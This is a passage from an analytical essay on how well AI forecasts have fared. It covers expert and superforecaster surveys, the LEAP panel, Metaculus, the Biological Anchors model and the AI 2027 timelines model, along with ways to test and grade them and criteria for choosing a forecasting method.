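| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

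On all six questions, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts. This made their forecasts worse for AI and better for hydrogen and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Expecting little change seems to have reduced the superforecasters' accuracy on some subjects about as much as it improved it on others.

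The comparison also mixes questions about capability with questions about deployment. One laboratory can achieve a benchmark score or an Olympiad medal with a single system. The carbon-capture question was about deployment, because companies have to finance, build and run plants before the tonnage rises, and the price of hydrogen also depends partly on plants in operation. The participants may therefore have underestimated capability and overestimated deployment, rather than misjudging AI and green technology in opposite directions. AI revenue is some evidence against this explanation, because it depends on deployment and respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey underestimated it. Six questions are too few to show which explanation is right.

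### Simple rules and the median

The tournament's participants were far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap like that between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

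The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Unlikely events favour "no change" in a short series of questions. Suppose ten questions each ask about a different disaster, and each disaster has a 3% chance of happening. About three times in four, none of them happens, and "no change", which amounts to a forecast of 0%, gets a perfect Brier score of 0. A forecaster who correctly says 3% scores 0.0009, and one who says 10% scores 0.01. Both do worse than "no change", even though it wrongly treats the disasters as impossible, and only a much longer series of questions would reveal that mistake.

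The scores in the AI questions changed enormously, so the forecasters' loss to "no change" over the whole tournament is little evidence of how they did on those questions. Their loss to the trend rule is more serious, but the institute's summary does not separate AI from the other subjects, so the trend rule may have won mostly on slow-moving quantities.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

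A median helps when some forecasts are too high and others are too low. If three people forecast a price of $3, $5 and $10 and the price turns out to be $6, their average error is $2.67, but the median is off by only $1. If they forecast $3, $4 and $5, all three are too low, and so is the median. The same thing happened on the AI and green-technology questions. For example, the experts' median forecast for hydrogen was $4 too low.

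### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Panelists get five or six questions about once a month. In the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

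AI Impacts invites everyone who published at certain venues, but LEAP looks for people policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues report that experts receive $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

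Even so, only about 7% of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists took part, including only 57 of the 1,640 from industry. People connected with effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of respondents to the first survey but only 14% of the original list. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the list. The institute gave underrepresented groups more weight, which hardly changed the results. Weighting can correct for the low share of laboratory employees, but not for any difference in opinion between those who answered and those who declined.

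The panel publishes the spread of its forecasts as well as the median. About half of the total variation comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's stated uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average.

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but some already have informative results.

| Question | When asked | Median expert | Result so far |
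|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Mid-2025, when it was 19% | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026, after the benchmark's correction |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro | November and December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon | April and May 2026, when it was 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
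| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Mid-2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Open; OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

Experts were too cautious about **FrontierMath**, and the public was even more so, with a median forecast of 50% for 2030. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. The benchmark was corrected in June 2026, which raised scores, so the 94% score somewhat exaggerates the error. But the best score on the original version had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. In about half a year, AI had made more than a third of the improvement that the median expert expected over more than five years.

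The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. Luck may explain part of this apparent five-year error, because the set has only 15 problems, as a reader points out in a comment under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while a score of 14% would have meant solving two. A model that can solve a fifth of such problems would get five or more right about one time in six. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The forecast for 2026 was too low on either figure.

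When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. The question stays open until the end of December, so the expert and superforecaster medians could still turn out to be right, particularly as METR has struggled to measure newer models.

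LEAP's question about AI solving a Millennium Prize problem shows how much resolution criteria matter. It asks about the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040, and resolves Yes only on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found the solution or gave substantial help. Mathematicians may need several years to validate OpenAI's proof, so the 2027 question could resolve No even if the proof is correct.

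One apparent underestimate came largely from bad data. LEAP told panellists that workers used generative AI in 2% of US work hours, based on an early version of a study. A later version put the figure for November 2024 at about 4.1%. Todd, himself a panellist, writes that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%. They had predicted that use would double from the level they were shown, which was faster than it grew from the revised level.

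### A share of votes reported as a probability

One of LEAP's first questions described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can write a prize-winning novel and no freelance software engineer can outperform it. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take people up to five days. In the "slow" scenario, it can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take people about eight hours. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for progress by then.

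The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". Murphy and colleagues at first presented these shares as probabilities. Correcting the wording could not recover the experts' probabilities, because nobody had asked the experts for them.

Two people with very different beliefs can both answer 23%. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4% to choose it if it doesn't. The share this person expects overall is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%. The other gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, and expects the same 80% to choose "rapid" if it happens but 17% to choose it if it doesn't. That comes to 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17%, or about 23%. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given a probability, in which case the average would mix two different quantities.

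The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario is extremely aggressive, since it includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panellist who expected AI to stop improving in 2025 would have had no better option than "slow", so the 28% does not measure how many expected a plateau.

The AGI question in the spring 2026 survey was better worded. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year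 was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These are real probabilities, though they are still about the panel's future opinion.

### Metaculus on AI questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and the platform combines the answers into a community prediction. Some of its AI questions attract very few people. The question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) drew 60 forecasters in three years, and the two questions below had 15 each in early 2025.

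Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) produced a clear overestimate. In early 2025, its median forecast was 65.7%, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. The result was 40.7%. An error of 25 points is large, although falling outside a range that should contain only half of all results is not in itself a sign of poor calibration. The forecasters had recently seen OpenAI's o3 raise the best reported score sharply, and they may have expected more jumps like it.

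The last estimate on Metaculus was 42.4%, less than two points too high. This accuracy is much less impressive because forecasters could update as the year's results came in. A fair comparison between Metaculus and a survey has to use forecasts from the same date.

The date of a forecast also matters for comparisons on the Olympiad. In early 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 21, 2025, with half of the probability between June 2025 and August 2026. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, although the question counts only models that the public can use. Participants in the 2022 tournament had thought gold by then very unlikely, but they were forecasting almost three years ahead and had not seen ChatGPT or o3. These few questions show that an open platform can be too optimistic as well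 as too cautious, but not whether Metaculus forecasters are better or worse than other groups at forecasting AI.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Forecasters have underestimated AI benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them. Several explanations are plausible, and they imply different future errors.

**Ignoring trends.** The tournament's participants were less accurate than trend extrapolation, and LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts also look slow compared with the recent trend. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to 19% in mid-2025, a gain of 2.4 in log-odds. The median expert expected a further gain of 2.5 by the end of 2030, only slightly more in five years than in the previous eight months or so. Panellists had the data, since LEAP shows them past results where it can. They may have decided that eight months was too short a history to extend by five years,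 which is a defensible reason to depart from a trend.

Todd averaged old and new trends in his early 2025 forecasts. LEAP's question about the 80% time horizon allows a rough check of this method, assuming that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

| Assumption from April 20, 2026 | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days, as from 2019 to 2025 | 3.5 hours |
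| Doubling every 97 days, as in the year to February 2026 | 9.3 hours |
| Midpoint of the two on a logarithmic scale | 5.7 hours |

The medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours are almost exactly what the old trend gives, while Todd's forecast of 6 hours is close to the midpoint. So on this question the typical panellist in effect expected growth to return to its long-run rate, rather than averaging. Panellists may have reached the figure some other way, such as by assuming one more doubling and adding a little.

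The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament all depended on language models becoming better at reading and reasoning. If one development drove all four, the chance that they would all happen could be as high as the probability each group gave to the least likely outcome, which was 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. A single surprise could therefore explain the experts' record fairly easily, and the superforecasters' less easily. If the four outcomes had been independent, the forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 for experts and 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters, which would be strong evidence that both groups had forecast badly.

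Shared surprises may not be the whole explanation, because only some forecasters stopped underestimating AI once they had seen the new systems. The Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath overshot after o3, as did the AI Digest respondents who answered after its announcement. But LEAP's experts were still too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro well after o3. Another surprise could explain their errors, but that explanation becomes less convincing each time it is used.

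**Forecasting questions favour benchmarks on which scores are about to rise quickly.** Testers design benchmarks to be hard but not impossible for current models, and question writers prefer benchmarks that have not saturated. When LEAP asked its question about LiveCodeBench Pro, four models had each solved one of the 15 hard problems. Together they had solved three, or 20%, which was already more than the median expert expected any single model to score in 2026. FrontierMath results also hinted that scores could rise. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, while the best score on a single run was 29%.

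This selection could make forecasters look worse than they would on a random sample of AI abilities. It does not excuse them entirely, because they could have learned how quickly earlier benchmarks had saturated and expected the same again. It also does not explain their error on the Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that was not designed around the AI systems of 2022.

**General views about AI.** Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. But a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence about human-level AI. If forecasters let a general view decide specific questions, one mistaken view could lower all their answers. This might explain why superforecasters gave much lower forecasts than experts in 2022. Among panellists who answered in both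 mid-2025 and spring 2026, however, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than experts do.

A shared surprise seems to best explain the results of the 2022 tournament, while LEAP's panellists seem to have expected recent progress to slow down. The time-horizon question will test the explanation for LEAP if METR can still measure the best models in December. A result near 3.5 hours would mean the panellists were right to expect slower growth, and one above 5 hours would add to the evidence that they gave the old trend too much weight.

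## Testing models and scenarios of advanced AI

Anyone can score a panel's forecast for December once January comes. A model that dates AGI to 2050, or a story about superintelligence in 2027, offers no such quick check. Four things about these forecasts can still fail a test before the date arrives:

- Inputs: newer measurements may contradict the estimates that went into the model.
- Sensitivity: changing one assumption at a time and recalculating shows which ones the date depends on.
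- Interim predictions: some of the events on the way to the final one should already have happened.
- Reproducibility: outsiders should be able to get the same date from the published equations and code.

A forecast can pass all four tests and still be wrong, but failing one is a good reason to rely on it less.

### From brain computation to a date

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 estimates when developers will be able to train transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two reviews on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, set out the calculation:

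1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computing power it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Repeat this for other "anchors", such as all the computation that animal brains did over evolutionary history, and combine the results as a weighted average.
4. Project how fast training methods will improve, how fast chips will get cheaper and how much more developers will spend.
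5. Find the year in which developers can afford the required amount.

The growth rates in the fourth step multiply. If developers can buy 2.8 times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit 1.3 times as effective, effective computing power grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Cotra expected roughly this growth.

A simplified version of the model shows how the forecast date depends on each input. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. If transformative AI would take 10³⁵ with the same methods, it would need 10¹² times as many. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time, except the last, which corrects the growth of both methods and computing power.

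| Assumption | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ operations, growth of 3.6 times a year | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Requirement 100 times larger | 25.2 | 2045 |
| Requirement 100 times smaller | 18.0 | 2038 |
| Methods improve by 200% a year instead of 30% | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Total growth of 10.7 times a year | 11.7 | 2032 |

(With one requirement and constant growth, the example does not reproduce Cotra's median of about 2050.)

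A hundredfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by less than four years, but an error in the yearly improvement of methods moves it by more than eight years because the error compounds.

### The input that was wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates behind Cotra's Biological Anchors and its successor, Tom Davidson's model, with measurements and projections by Epoch AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing power fairly accurately, but they expected methods to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Effective computing power grew 10.7 times a year instead of the predicted 3.6. Underestimating the improvement in methods accounts for roughly three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

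Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a paper on six image-recognition models, which found that the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered the figure, reasoning that researchers can make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on general intelligence. Her adjustment explains about a third of the error. The rest came from the paper, which measured progress on a task that was by then fairly easy. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

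Davidson's model had a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, the date became 2030.

Astral Codex Ten describes this as encouraging, because correcting two inputs was enough to produce a date that fits current expectations. But AGI has not arrived and those expectations could be wrong too, so the agreement does not test the model. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten suggests that the original date may have depended on what sounded reasonable. If Cotra had started with faster progress in methods, she might have adjusted other inputs, without meaning to deceive anyone, until the date sounded reasonable again. Nobody can check this now, but modellers can guard against such adjustments by publishing their inputs before they calculate the result.

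Cotra gave readers a tool for changing her inputs, but her model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's typical forecast. This was probably because she entered some growth rates as single values instead of ranges, as Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research pointed out. Many critics focused instead on the stranger anchors, but keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the date.

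Sensitivity analysis cannot catch a mistake in a model's structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to Cotra's Biological Anchors because he expected someone to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten judged that no such shift had happened by 2026, but readers could not have learned that in advance by changing the model's inputs.

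### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which does the work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows within the year. The story then splits into two endings that depend on what the government does, and one is fatal for humanity. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. He also describes a trade-off between detail and plausibility. If a story has 20 independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 12%.

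The model that supports the date is in an appendix. One of its two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters Nikola Jurkovic and Lifland set that length at a month and a half and ten years of human work, respectively. Both started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% chance to steady doubling and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

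If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then:

Time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T ÷ a, which is 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. On this curve, AI reaches every time horizon, however long, in less than 45 months.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the 10%. It uses 167 working hours per month and leaves out every other part of the model.

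| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a horizon of 1.5 months | Months to a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 |

The forecasters' main disagreement is over the threshold, which Lifland sets 80 times higher than Jurkovic. If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's threshold is reached 28 months after Jurkovic's. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap shrinks to about eight months, and at 20% it is only two.

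### The criticism and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the equations and code and points out that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. If AI systems could manage only tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds, they would need about 17 years to reach Jurkovic's threshold with steady doubling, but 45 months on the superexponential curve. That is only 15 months more than if they had started at 15 minutes. The model's forecast therefore hardly depends on the measurements of present ability it starts with.

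The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. titotal found their arguments for it weak. One was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

Other checks went badly too:

- A hindcast failed. Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was going about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in methods by 3% to 30%.
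- The second method, which the forecasters preferred, appeared to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench. The code contained no such curve. The forecasters had chosen the date themselves, and Lifland said that the curve had only "informed" their choice.
- A graph that the scenario's authors shared widely did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed this and agreed that it did not represent the model's results.

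The most general objection is that METR's series then had only 11 points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters, and both matched the data closely. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal for finding mistakes and paid a $500 reward. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, but later added that the corrections might move their median significantly. In a longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project disagrees with most of the criticisms and denies that the mistakes make the model bad. Lifland's revised version treats the 10% as uncertain. Its two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

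The critique shows that the model added less support for 2027 than readers might assume from its hundreds of lines of code, because a few judgements about the shape of a curve largely determined its forecast. It does not show that 2027 is impossible, and titotal does not offer another date. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing the code, which let outsiders discover this. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that defends using such models, came from someone who had already run the code with the superexponential curve switched off but had missed many of the problems titotal found. Titotal tested the model in spare time, whereas Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential models in this way routinely.

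The scenario's authors have since replaced the model. An August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear what time horizon an "automated coder" needs, or whether any finite one would do. (An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers.) The update therefore adds two other ways to date this milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. A simple version of the uplift method needs only three inputs:

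Months = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone, and D is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo estimates that u is 2, U is 20 and D is 5, which gives 21 months. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thinks selection made these figures too low, while Anthropic's staff put their own at about 4. Changing u to 1.2 gives 33 months, and changing it to 4 gives 13. Most of the range comes from u, which should be observable today.

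Kokotajlo has become slightly more confident because all three methods give nearly the same date. This agreement is weak support, since the same few people chose the inputs for all three and admit that they may have leaned towards the answer they expected. Lifland's way of handling such doubts has worked better so far. In 2025 his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for errors he had not found. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

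### What "65% of the pace" means

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by dividing actual progress on each measure by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. However, faulty problems in the benchmark may have put 85% out of reach.

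Their overall figure of about 65% is an average of such ratios across several categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reasonably preferred the lower figure, even though it made their forecast look worse, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of ability.

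In the August update, the AI Futures Project calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. These dates assume a constant pace, but in their earlier grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. Accounting for this slowdown moved the start of the scenario's final phase, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, from late 2027 to mid-2028.

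The average also combines measures that have little in common. By the first grading, OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation lagged. Progress on "research uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that this was mainly because they had changed their estimate of the starting point, so the figure is weaker evidence against a story about AI improving itself than it seems.

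For example, suppose forecasters think that AI already makes research 1.30 times as fast and predict 1.60 a year later. They then learn that the first figure was really 1.05, and the second turns out to be 1.35. Measured from the original estimate, progress is 0.05 out of the predicted 0.30, or 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it is 0.30 out of 0.30, or 100%. Both percentages are correct, but the 17% doesn't show that the speedup grew at the predicted rate, and the 100% doesn't show that it is still well below the forecast level.

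The basis for grading a forecast can also change. Progress on the time horizon was 66% as fast as on the graph that titotal had criticised, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the actual model. The latest grade, 70% to 90%, is not directly comparable with the original 65%, because the AI Futures Project dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Faster progress probably explains part of the rise, and the removal of a poor result on SWE-bench Verified may explain some of the rest.

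Most importantly, the figure covers the less controversial half of *AI 2027*. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a reader describes the scenario as two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and another of a sudden leap, and objects that success with the first does not imply the second. Interim results can favour one theory over another only where they predict different things. The AI Futures Project once suggested that AI was naively "on track" to reach human level in 2030, because respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey expected that date and were about right on benchmarks. But respondents with later dates had forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

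### Outside graders

Grades by people outside the project vary more than the authors' own. In autumn 2025, six months after the scenario was published, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that progress was about one month behind it, which would be about 83% of the scenario's pace.

By spring 2026, an independent tracker had classified 53 of the scenario's predictions, 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track.

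| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The success rate depends heavily on how the predictions are counted. Without the "emerging" and untestable predictions, it is 27 out of 31, or 87%. If only confirmed predictions count as successes, out of all 53, it is 26%. The tracker's owner noticed that predictions about security and politics tended to come true early, while most of those about capability ran late. This pattern might be real, but a loosely worded prediction about politics is also easier to match to a news story than a predicted benchmark score.

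FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had contributed to the timelines model, shows how hard it is to judge whether a scenario's details came true. In the scenario, OpenBrain's "AI safety sympathizers" lose their jobs or influence. FutureSearch compares this with the US defence secretary's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a federal judge blocked. Both involve safety and politics, but the first concerns individual employees and the second a whole company, and it is unclear what event would not have counted as a match. FutureSearch admits that it has no way to measure how many details of a story were right, but it still moved its own forecast for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

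A forecaster's good record does not prove that a new scenario is right either. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions it lists include US limits on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI victories over people at the board game Diplomacy, which came about three years earlier than he predicted. The record is impressive, but this assessment is not independent, since Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also helped to write *AI 2027*. People also remember this scenario because it did well, and nobody has counted the others from 2021 that did not.

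### Hits and misses without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by making about ten separate predictions each year, most of which name an event or a threshold, and grading them 12 months later. Of the 69 graded predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The 2025 predictions had a lower share of full hits, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

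These predictions came without probabilities, so we can't tell from the record whether the forecasters were well calibrated. If partial hits count as misses, 48% of the predictions came true. Had the forecasters privately given each prediction a 48% chance, they would be perfectly calibrated overall, with a Brier score of 0.25. Had they been 90% sure of each one, they would be severely overconfident, with a Brier score of 0.43. The 48% hit rate also doesn't show how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report argues that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, which would make 48% a good result, but it gives no estimate of how often such events happen.

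The State of AI Report's predictions have deadlines, which make its misses informative. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, although chips were central to US export controls by 2022. A grader of *AI 2027* might have called the same prediction "emerging". Even with deadlines, some grades come too soon. The report also predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections. *The Calls We Got Right* lists this as a partial hit because November's results were not yet known, when it should have left the prediction ungraded.

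### Scenarios as preparation

When they launched *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would resemble reality closely enough to help people prepare. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend using AGI forecasts to prepare. Similarly, defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences.

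This purpose excuses a wrong date when the preparation does not depend on the date. An AI company that protected its models better after reading the story would lose little if dangerous systems came in 2030 instead of 2027. But the purpose does not excuse a wrong date that leads someone to give up a career or spend their savings because they think the end is two years away, and titotal reports seeing people base life decisions on the scenario.

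Scenarios can also be wrong about how events unfold. In AI 2027's chapter on mid-2026, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together in one national effort. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this does not seem to have happened. A government that had planned around a single Chinese project would have prepared for the wrong rival, even if the scenario had put that project at a later date.

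The forecasters behind the scenario rarely rely on the excuse themselves. They describe comparing the story with reality as another way to forecast AI timelines, and Kokotajlo moved his latest date one month earlier because of the 75% pace. By the same reasoning, a poor match must be able to move a date later. They have accepted this in practice. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had slipped to late 2029 by the start of 2026, then moved up to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

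Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This condition makes sense for a technical forecast, because a law that slows AI down would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology. But it could make future misses harder to judge, because almost any late arrival could be blamed on regulation or caution. To keep the forecast testable, the forecasters would need to say in advance how large a slowdown would void it and who would decide whether one had happened.

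## Choosing a method by cost, time and feasibility

In spring 2026 the experts on the LEAP panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Extending METR's long-run trend gives 3.5 hours, and one analyst can do that calculation in a few minutes. The panel's fees come to as much as $738,000 a year, or $10,000 to $12,000 per question, if all 339 experts earn $2,000 and all 60 superforecasters earn $1,000. Someone who needed only the time horizon would have gained almost nothing from the panel, though it can also answer questions that have no trend line.

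### Criteria besides accuracy

Yokum and Armstrong (1995), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked forecasting researchers, teachers, practitioners and decision makers to rate 13 criteria for choosing a method on a scale from 1 to 7. The 322 respondents rated accuracy highest on average (6.20), followed by timeliness (5.89), cost savings from better decisions (5.75) and ease of interpretation (5.69). The costs of developing and maintaining a method averaged 4.86 and 4.73, so respondents cared more about the savings from a forecast than about its cost. The 40 decision makers rated flexibility and ease of implementation higher than the other groups did.

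The ratings don't show how much accuracy respondents would give up for speed or a lower price, because respondents did not have to choose between the criteria. All 13 criteria averaged above the midpoint of the scale.

A second questionnaire came closer to real choices by asking about specific situations. At a conference in 1993, 27 forecasters rated seven criteria in eight situations, such as having many forecasts to make or few. About 41% of the time, they rated another criterion at least as highly as accuracy, and they did this more often in situations with many forecasts to make. Timeliness had ranked second in the first survey, but it was reworded as "quickly provides forecasts" in this one and came last. A forecast that takes six months is still timely if the decision is a year away, so the two phrases differ more in meaning than Yokum and Armstrong had thought.

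Rating the methods themselves is harder. Georgoff and Murdick scored 20 methods on 16 criteria in a 1986 chart. Armstrong (2001), in *Selecting Forecasting Methods*, points out that the chart had 320 cells but they cited only ten empirical studies, so most of it was their opinion. He prefers published comparisons of methods, though these rarely cover anything like AI.

The National Research Council compared three working systems for forecasting technology. Its committee chose systems that covered several technologies, consulted many experts and let the committee meet their staff. The sponsor requested one of the three.

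- TechCast asked about 100 volunteer experts when new technologies would reach the market, and every answer updated the forecast online.
- Delta Scan, a British government project, collected the views of more than 250 experts in 100 papers about the next 50 years.
- X2 combined seven workshops, an online platform and role-playing games, one of which drew 7,000 players.

The committee graded each system on its data sources, forecasting methods, team, output, processing tools and general attributes, such as openness. Most of the grades were "partially meets", so the comments are more informative. TechCast was simple to run and always current. Delta Scan had the clearest output, but updating it meant repeating every step, and it was last updated in 2006. X2 had too few participants per forecast for meaningful statistics. The comments could help a buyer see which system was easiest to maintain,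 but the six characteristics did not include accuracy, and the committee described costs only in words such as "modest".

### The AI methods compared

The table compares seven methods of forecasting AI on the practical criteria from this literature. Horizon means how far ahead a method is useful. Entries in italics are judgements, and the rest are reported figures or simple calculations from them.

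| Method | People and money | Time to a result | Data and skills | Horizon | Ease of explanation | Ease of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
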